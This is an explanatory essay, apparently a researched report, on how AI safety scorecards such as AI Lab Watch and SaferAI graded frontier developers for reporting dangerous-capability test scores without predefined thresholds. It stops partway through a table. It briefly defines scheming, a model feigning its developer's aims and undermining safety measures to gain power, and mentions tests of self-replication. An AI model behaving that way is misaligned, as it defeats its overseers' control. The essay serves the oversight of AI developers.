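# How AI safety scorecards graded developers for missing evaluation thresholds

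## What a predefined threshold is and how its absence can be graded

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. A test might consist of questions about growing viruses, or a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. Developers publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Many also publish a safety framework, a standing policy on how they find, measure and limit severe risks. Since 2024, several outside groups have graded these documents. They mark developers down for reporting a model's score without having said beforehand which score would count as dangerous or safe.

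### From a threat to a score

A test score supports a conclusion about safety only as part of a four-step argument. First, the developer names a threat, such as a novice making a dangerous virus with a model's help. Second, it describes how capable a model would have to be to make that threat serious. This description is the capability threshold, and it is usually given in words rather than numbers. Third, the developer picks a test and a score on that test to represent the capability. Fourth, it commits to a response if a model reaches that score, such as stronger safeguards, further testing or a delayed release.

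*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a cybersecurity example in which an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that employees of a company, such as a power company, might use to attack their employer. These employees can already program and know the site, so a test of general coding skill would reveal little about the danger. They lack the skill to move between machines inside the network without setting off alarms, so the threshold is set at malicious code that spreads through the network and that standard security products would probably miss. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is directly relevant to the threat and that experts can measure without much difficulty. They also want experts to agree, from the results, on whether the model has exceeded it, so they want any disagreement about the threshold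 to be raised while the test is being designed.

A capability threshold limits risk indirectly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which directly sets the maximum acceptable risk. An example is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled, but developers mostly use capability thresholds because abilities are easier to measure than probabilities of disaster.

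In its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three common ways to draw a conclusion from a score. Testers can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. They can check for a single skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in an attack, such as laboratory technique. Or they can have novices act out a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and count how many more succeed with it. All three methods need a point of comparison, which a score alone does not provide.

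### Ruling in and ruling out

A rule-out criterion is a test result that would justify concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a rule-in criterion is one that would justify concluding that it has the capability. Both are set before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, treats them as the strongest forms of performance threshold (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

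A single test can seldom both rule a serious risk out and rule it in. A model that fails an easy virology quiz is probably of little use to a would-be bioterrorist, but one that passes may only be good at quizzes. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) took much the same view of the biology tests developers were then using. They considered low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because question sets leave out most of what makes real laboratory work hard. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, offered funding for tests demanding enough to rule serious risks in.

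So a developer may be unable to rule out that a model is dangerous even though no one has shown that it is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out after the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests. A version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also contains a written rule-out criterion for the ability to automate AI research. Under this criterion, it is sufficient to test for an earlier checkpoint, a lesser ability that a model would reach first, because a model that falls short of the checkpoint has presumably not passed the threshold.

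The criterion must come before the result mainly because the people who interpret the score have a stake in it. A developer that finds its model over the threshold faces extra work and perhaps a later release, and Ho and Berg point out that this gives companies a reason to test or report too little. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, whether they intend to or not. Unintended underestimation seems to me harder to guard against. A team that sees an unexpectedly high score will look for reasons to discount the test, and some of those reasons will be good, but it would have looked less hard had the score been low. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to set their score ranges before running a test and to state in the system card whether they did.

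### An invented example: 60% on a biology test

Suppose a developer gives a new model a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting experiments with viruses, and the model gets 60% of the answers right.

In one version of the story, the developer wrote down a rule-out line of 50% a month earlier. It reasoned that science undergraduates score about 50% on the test and could not carry out the experiments, so a model that scores lower is very unlikely to help a novice much. If the model scored 50% or above, the developer said, it would run a longer trial with human volunteers and keep stronger safeguards in place until the trial was over. The model scored 60%, so the developer cannot claim that the model lacks the ability. Nobody can claim that the model has the ability either, because the developer set no rule-in line. But the developer did say what it would do next, and a reader of the system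 card can check whether it did so.

In the other version, the developer sets no threshold beforehand. It reports the same 60%, says the model "remains below expert level" (suppose experts average 75%), and releases it. This may be the right decision, but the developer could have said the same about a score of 45% or 70%. If the model had scored 80%, the developer could truthfully have said that multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work. A reader cannot name any score that would have led to a different decision, and so cannot tell whether the test affected it.

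The threshold's position also matters. McCaslin and colleagues include a specimen report with a very similar test, in which a score below 60%, the level of human novices, rules the capability out and any higher score means more testing is needed. The invented model narrowly misses being cleared, but a 65% threshold would have cleared it. Because a developer can set a threshold in advance and still choose the wrong one, the STREAM standard also calls for a brief justification.

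### Four deficits that raters lump together

"No threshold" can mean several things, and they do not have the same remedy.

A developer may have no safety framework at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had promised to publish one and had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. Such companies may still test their models, but outsiders have no stated policy to judge the results against.

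A framework can also include a threshold that is too vague to apply. Stelling and colleagues object to terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" when the developer attaches no measurable condition to them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches a threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Two careful people could disagree about whether the same model meets that threshold.

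A clearer threshold may still have no test score attached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the wording of twelve frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Anthropic's concerned a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's even specified a baseline, the tools available in 2021. It is fairly easy to picture what a model past either threshold would do. Neither wording, though, includes a result on any particular test that would show a model had got there. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it difficult to determine whether a model has reached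 one. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller company, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. (The boundary with vague wording is admittedly blurry. "Significantly help" leaves plenty to judgement as well.)

Finally, a developer may report a score without interpreting it, like the 60% above, even if its framework is excellent. Ho and Berg describe a similar problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4. For one trial of weapons planning, Anthropic set the threshold at a fivefold improvement over what people managed with the internet alone. Those people had scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or explained how it chose the threshold, so readers could not work out what it meant. By Ho and Berg's account, Anthropic still reported its biology tests more fully than any of the other seven developers they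 examined. Critics could not look for this problem at four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) because, as far as Ho and Berg knew, those developers had released no information about such tests.

### What developers promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model had breached them, and to monitor how close it was to doing so. They promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and state what they would do if a model met or exceeded a threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model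 at all. According to METR, four more companies joined later, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

The commitments are voluntary, although legislators in the EU and California have since written thresholds into legal requirements. No clause requires a threshold to be numerical. A closing note permits thresholds based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model, and adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The note does not specify who should be able to assess this. A worded threshold with no test attached probably falls short if outsiders must be able to assess it, but almost any wording will pass if the developer's own judgement is enough. The signatories may also change their approach as the science evolves, provided they explain the change publicly.

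### The case for leaving thresholds in words

Developers' main reason for keeping thresholds qualitative is that the science of measurement is immature. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, says qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from long records of component failures. AI developers have no such records, and any numbers they offer often come from consulting experts. The Forum's earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), acknowledges that even how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold was an open question, but warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

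The best evidence for the argument comes from Anthropic, which tried setting capability levels in advance. Announcing the third version of its policy after more than two years of using it, Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models by then passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

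I find this persuasive about rule-in criteria and about risk thresholds stated as probabilities, but much weaker as a defence of having no rule-out criterion. By Anthropic's account, the easy tests supported a claim of low risk until models began to pass them, which is how a rule-out test should work. The company lacked a way to interpret results once models passed, but a developer can decide beforehand how it will act in that uncertainty.

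Gekker and colleagues note that an overly strict test can hold back a harmless model and make people less likely to trust the test when a real danger appears. That is a reason to call a threshold provisional and revise it openly. It hardly excuses reporting a score without interpreting it, particularly since STREAM gives a developer full credit on the relevant criterion for stating that a test carries little weight in its safety assessment.

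### Who grades what

The rating efforts examine different documents. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one researcher, covers both what developers promise and what they report about their tests. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, now grades only promises. It scores frameworks on 65 criteria, including measurable indicators of risk and of how well safeguards work. Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered system cards and research papers. The AI Safety Index grades both promises and reported practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is the part of the index's evidence that covers how companies define their thresholds. STREAM applies only to reported tests and gives no credit for information published outside the report under review.

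## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's scorecard and review of evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried that powerful future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 without funding or an organisation. The website listed actions that would make a developer's models safer, recorded which of them each developer was taking, and converted the results into percentages. He had hoped to attract public attention. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he explained that he had realised weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it, and had launched largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

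Stein-Perlman relied on public information, which limited what he could assess. Some readers thought Google deserved a better security score because of its long experience protecting data. He shared their impression but could not find objective criteria for judging this from outside the company. Thresholds are hard to assess for the same reason, since a developer may use a rule-out score internally without publishing it.

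### Thresholds and open weights in the first version

At least one criterion in the 2024 scorecard depended on a threshold. A developer could meet it by keeping its most powerful models private, or by running them on its own servers and letting customers send in requests. A developer that published its model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, could also meet it if it named a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop doing so.

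Some commenters on the launch announcement objected that the scorecard still penalised open weights. One argued that publishing weights was not clearly harmful at the time, and that Meta did weigh costs and benefits, since it had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes. Another reader at first thought the objection mistaken, because of the exception for developers with a stopping point, but agreed with it after reading the neighbouring criteria. Those required particular countermeasures, such as checking customers' identities, which nobody can impose on people running a downloaded copy. The reader also doubted that such measures were worthwhile for the low-risk models of 2024. So a company with an excellent policy on when to withhold weights could have lost points for lacking safeguards it did not yet need.

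Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and that some wording on his site contradicted the exception, though he doubted that a correction would change any company's score. He suggested giving a company credit for checking identities, or for showing that it was ready to do so and had set a capability or risk threshold, not too high, at which it would start. The discussion then turned to the problem that a company might earn points just by saying what it would do later. One commenter found this unacceptable for security, where a company should have to demonstrate its protections. Any rubric that rewards thresholds has this problem to some degree, because a company that sets a threshold is only promising to act once a model reaches it.

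The first version treated voluntary commitments inconsistently. The commenter who had defended open weights complained that its training category gave a lot of points for them, even though a company can easily break them. The same commenter was surprised that Microsoft got only 1% for risk assessment despite having signed voluntary commitments to the White House that covered such testing. But signing a commitment is weak evidence of testing, and later that year Stein-Perlman still saw no sign that Microsoft planned to run dangerous capability evaluations.

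### What he wanted a threshold to do

In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a list of good practices for developers, he wrote that a developer should describe a capability threshold for each threat and translate it into a test score, at least while its case for safety is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. He acknowledged that this translation is hard. A developer that cannot do it could instead pick a lower score that would make it reassess the risk, which would work much like a rule-out criterion. It could also commit to an upper bound.

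Stein-Perlman also wanted a safety buffer, with the score that triggers action set below the score that would indicate real danger. The buffer allows for abilities that testers may fail to draw out, and for techniques discovered after the test that get more out of the same model. It can also give a developer some months' warning.

He found a buffer that was too small in Google DeepMind's plans. The company intended to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Its researchers had tentatively proposed a warning score for a model's ability to spread copies of itself. A model that reached this score would probably be less than a sixfold increase away from the capability threshold, and Stein-Perlman objected that the distance should almost certainly be more than sixfold. Suppose a model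 scores just under the warning line, and a fourfold increase would take it to the threshold. The next test comes after a sixfold increase, by which time the model has passed the threshold and nobody has had a warning. (DeepMind had not put the proposed line into its safety framework anyway.)

DeepMind graded models from 0 to 4 on most of its tests, but it had not decided in advance which grade would matter, and some tests ran out of tasks well before grade 4. OpenAI had described its risk levels in words without tying them to particular tests. Stein-Perlman judged that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all doing poorly at setting thresholds. In the same post, he ranked companies on how they ran and reported their tests, leaving thresholds out. DeepMind came first, but he endorsed the order only weakly.

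### The 2025 rubric

The rebuilt scorecard covered seven companies in seven categories. The table gives the percentage scores that AI Lab Watch displayed on 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
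| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

"Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman based each category's weight on how much the category currently mattered for safety and how much his criteria could reveal about it. A low weight can therefore mean that a topic is minor or that outsiders can see little of it.

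The overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14
= 11.88 + 0.63 + 9.52 + 1.44 + 0.36 + 2.80 + 0.84 = 27.47

About 12 of Anthropic's 27 points came from risk assessment and nearly 10 from safety research. Anthropic led DeepMind by 6 points, about 4 of which came from risk assessment. OpenAI scored slightly higher than DeepMind on risk assessment but finished behind it overall, mostly because it scored lower on safety research.

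Missing thresholds fit most naturally under risk assessment. Stein-Perlman's description of that category called on companies to use tests and experiments to find out whether a model is dangerous yet, or how close it is to becoming so, and to prepare to examine how a model would behave when the stakes are high. The description does not mention thresholds. Stein-Perlman divided each category into narrower, weighted criteria, but the copies of the scorecard from July and September 2025 do not include their wording. It is therefore not established whether a company lost points for failing to say what would show danger, or how many. Any loss could not have been large. If one criterion had made up a tenth of the category, a company that failed it completely would have lost 2.7 points overall.

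The risk assessment scores changed little before the scorecard ended. By September, OpenAI's score had risen from 32% to 34%, and Meta's and xAI's from 1% to 6% each, while the other four companies' scores had not changed. Scores in other categories rose or fell by a few points.

### Are the percentages guesswork?

When Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website then had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would leave out a lot of real information. One of the site's designers also defended the numbers, saying that readers would otherwise face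 a huge amount of prose, and that an unusually high or low score shows them where to look.

Another commenter called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The percentage is a weighted share of the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, so 100% would mean that a company had done everything on it. It is not the probability that the company's models are safe, and a reader of the first version had already warned that a company could come top and still pose an unacceptable risk. But the commenter was right that every stage involves judgement. On the scorecard itself, Stein-Perlman called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers."

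The category weights have little effect on the ranking. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, Meta and xAI 4% each, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. The order is the same apart from the tie between Meta and xAI. Anyone disputing the ranking would therefore do better to start with the category scores, which are just as much a matter of judgement as the weights, and with the written evidence behind them.

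### Results without reasons

Stein-Perlman made his case about thresholds most directly in the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published test results and concluded that at least some of their models were not too dangerous. He argued that the companies usually did not explain how their results supported this conclusion, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where the models often seemed to perform well.

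OpenAI's o3 is his clearest example. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which implies that they could not do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The tests were not laboratory work, so the results do not prove that o3 could help a novice make a weapon. But they do not rule it out either, and OpenAI did not say what other evidence ruled it out or what result would have changed its conclusion.

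OpenAI also did not say what score on its cybersecurity tests would be sufficient. It said that its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them.

DeepMind gave readers less information. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology because the model did not consistently or completely help people through the main bottlenecks. It based this judgement on open-ended testing that it did not describe in detail. It published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

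In cybersecurity, DeepMind did have an early warning threshold, and it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it, meaning that a revised version might reach the capability threshold within months. The warning was apparently triggered when the model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges. As Stein-Perlman noted in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), DeepMind did not publish the warning threshold or how it would decide that a model had reached the capability threshold. DeepMind deserves some credit for reporting the warning, but outsiders could not check the next model against the same threshold.

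Anthropic's reports contain many thresholds, but a grader who checked only for their presence would have missed the problems Stein-Perlman found. He complained that the company mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on, and he called two of the thresholds absurd. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had declared one set of biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models a few months later, it reported that they were below the threshold on those questions without mentioning that it had given up on the test.

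He did find a better passage in the system card for the Claude 4 models, a rule-out argument that included its reasoning. Anthropic explained that a model without the skills needed for a certain class of hacking challenges would be unlikely to attack systems on its own or to help experts much, so failing those challenges was good evidence of safety. But Anthropic placed more weight on other cybersecurity tests. For one group of three, it disclosed only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than its predecessor, which had already passed two of them.

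The remaining companies offered little to interpret. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber abilities but did not share the results. xAI had run no such tests but said it planned to at some point. Stein-Perlman was not aware of any tests by Microsoft or DeepSeek.

One commenter disagreed with the complaint about Anthropic's thresholds, arguing that very high ones are defensible because current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them but be far less useful in practice. That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic could have made it in the system card. The commenter agreed that the company's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem.

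Stein-Perlman thought the remedy should be easy: companies would report their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. A company that knows what would change its mind could explain this in a few paragraphs, but Anthropic's later trouble with ambiguous levels suggests that some companies do not know.

### Why the same model can score 5% or 100%

A threshold is useful only if the score a developer compares with it is accurate, and that score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it will be for determined users, who can give it tools and correct its formatting errors.

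In the most extreme case, Meta ran a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval 2 on its models, saw low scores, and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Researchers at Google then reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, both ordinary techniques. The score on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta had used an invalid method to reach its conclusion, though he did not think the model was dangerous. When Meta published the next version of the tests, it acknowledged the missing techniques as a limitation but left them out again.

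On its only test of AI research ability, DeepMind first gave the model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. With any threshold between those two scores, the scoring method would have determined whether the model was cleared.

Allowing several attempts makes sense when a user can try again or easily pick out the best answer. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate is usually easy to improve. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only one attempt at a set of software tasks, and Stein-Perlman argued that this made the threshold for those tasks too high. He added that someone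 reasonable at Anthropic disagreed with him.

His other example from Anthropic is less certain. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the model before it. METR had previously reached 51% with that older model. If elicitation explains this 30-point gap, its effect was about ten times the improvement Anthropic was trying to measure. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman had not investigated how much the two methods of reporting differed. He also described his elicitation examples as cherry-picked, since companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that a threshold has little meaning unless the developer also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the prompting, but they don't establish how often companies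 underestimate their models or by how much on average.

### From missing thresholds to safeguards

Stein-Perlman collected the details of these criticisms on a separate website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he described in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) as mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals. As far as he knew, nobody else was covering companies' dangerous capability evaluations together with their planned responses. He was unsure how much the subject mattered. He thought good tests were better than none, but he did not expect the results to affect companies' behavior much.

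By the end of the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. A missing rule-out score in biology mattered less for those models, because the developers no longer claimed that the abilities were absent. Stein-Perlman began to examine the safeguards instead, chiefly the filters that block dangerous answers and the security that protects model weights from theft. He found decent evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and almost no information about DeepMind's.

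Thresholds still mattered in cybersecurity and wherever a company protected one model more heavily than another. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. To justify treating them differently, Anthropic needed a capability threshold that Sonnet 4 fell below and a reason for setting it there.

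In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the AI Lab Watch scorecard and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The newsletter also stopped. In June 2026 Reletter's directory listing for *AI Lab Watch* still gave September 2025 as the date of the latest issue.

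## SaferAI's risk management ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have spent decades learning to prevent rare disasters. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, used his own list of actions that would make a developer's models safer. SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and a far more detailed set in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues describe the later method and its results in a paper they revised in April 2026.

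### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

The criteria follow a procedure that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They had noticed that AI developers' safety frameworks hardly referred to the existing literature on risk management. Their procedure starts with an explicit risk tolerance, which they thought those frameworks badly lacked.

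A risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer will accept, much the same as what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call a risk threshold. Ideally it combines a probability with a severity over a period of time. Stelling and colleagues' example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Severity can be hard to quantify, so Campos and colleagues would for now accept the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

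Aviation already has such a tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too. Until they do, a developer that states no tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts, though outsiders mostly cannot tell how much that is.

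A developer cannot directly compare a test result with a yearly probability of disaster, so it has to translate its risk tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a capability test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The developer pairs each KRI threshold with a KCI threshold. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold, and if they cannot, development stops until they can.

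Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its model enables a certain type of cyberattack. It estimates that a model scoring 40% on a set of hacking tasks would create a 5% chance without safeguards. Safeguards that stop 80% of attempts would reduce this to 1%, so the developer pairs a KRI threshold of 40% with a KCI threshold of 80%. A model scoring 60% might create a 20% chance, and its safeguards would then have to stop 95% of attempts. (With real safeguards, the risk would not fall in exact proportion to the attempts stopped.) Any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

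If this developer's best safeguards stop only 80% of attempts, it cannot go ahead with the model that scores 60%. Campos and colleagues consider this the normal situation for the most serious risks, since developers have few safeguards against them. The KCI is then more or less fixed, but the developer can still vary how capable it makes the model.

The 5% and the 20% in the example would have to come from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, with an estimate for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts. A Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, compare them and estimate again, could establish which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A set of tasks chosen this way would be a KRI with a known meaning,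 which ordinary benchmarks lack.

They want developers to finish nearly all of this before the final training run. After that, a developer would only need to measure the KRIs and let testers look for unforeseen risks. It would therefore set its thresholds before it had a score. A KRI threshold is closer to a rule-out criterion than a rule-in one, because reaching it indicates only that the risk *may* exceed the tolerance unless the developer does more.

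### Why SaferAI stopped reading system cards

In October 2024, SaferAI rated companies on a five-point scale, using everything they had published, including system cards and research papers. In its later ratings, it assessed only their safety frameworks, giving a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria.

Stelling and colleagues made the change partly because a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a system card or paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a list of categories. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention the practice, a grader cannot tell whether the company still does it. The researchers also thought the old method could favour large companies, which publish more, and found that system cards varied too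 much in detail to compare, even within the same company.

These are good reasons, but the change moved SaferAI away from the problem Stein-Perlman focused on. Reporting a test score without interpreting it now doesn't lower a company's rating, and even a carefully explained pass mark in a system card raises the rating only if the framework also contains it. The 125% threshold that Ho and Berg found in Anthropic's system card would not affect the rating.

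The ranking also leaves out companies without a framework. Mistral AI promised one in Seoul but did not publish it, so it has no score. Cohere, a Canadian developer that did publish one, ranks last.

SaferAI's two rounds of ratings are hard to compare because it changed both the scale and the documents it assessed. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Meta's score had risen from 14% to 22% by July 2025 and that Anthropic had scored highest, at 35%. Some of Meta's improvement is probably real, since it had published its first framework that February, but it is unclear how its 2024 publications would have scored under the new criteria.

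### How a sentence becomes a percentage

Graders can give seven marks on each criterion:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

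The steps between marks are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought that distinguishing silence from a passing mention needed more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a company had implemented its safety measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own descriptions of the marks encourage this reading because they repeatedly refer to "implementation". But the graders read only the framework, so they gave a mark of 100% for what a company had written.

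SaferAI has a short checklist for each criterion. To score well for numerical key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds, a framework should contain at least one threshold that can be measured before release for every type of risk. A company can also get some credit without a threshold if it names a benchmark but doesn't say what score would matter. SaferAI reasons, correctly, that a measurable indicator is better than a vague one.

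A company also gets a lower mark for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Google DeepMind's earlier framework said that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. The September 2025 version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", so Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's mark for monitoring whether its safeguards still work.

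They acknowledge that loose wording can be sensible in a document meant to help a company work out its own methods. It is much less useful in a document that outsiders are supposed to hold the company to. On some criteria, a company can compensate by having an independent party check its work, because the graders use the higher of the two marks.

One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the rubric's four parts, and another marked the fourth, on governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. They marked twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 marks in total, and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the marks and suggesting improvements.

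### What a missing threshold costs

The rubric has four parts, each worth 25 points out of 100: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Thresholds come under risk analysis and evaluation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a sheet of indicators for this part, with the same criteria and weights as SaferAI's. The weights are nested, so a criterion's value is the product of the weights above it.

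Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of the part. Within that, 80% is for defining the tolerance and 20% for the process of choosing it, and the 80% is split equally among three criteria. One of them is therefore worth

0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.33 = 0.023, or about 2.3 points out of 100.

The other 65% of the part is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and rules. KRIs make up 30% of that, and numerical KRI thresholds are 45% of the KRI mark:

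0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.022, or about 2.2 points.

The same calculation gives the value of the other criteria that relate to thresholds. The last column shows the highest mark any of the twelve companies received in the April 2026 version.

| Criterion | Points out of 100 | Best mark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance described in words | 2.3 | 75% (Meta) |
| Risk tolerance with a probability attached | 2.3 | 10% (OpenAI, Meta, Magic) |
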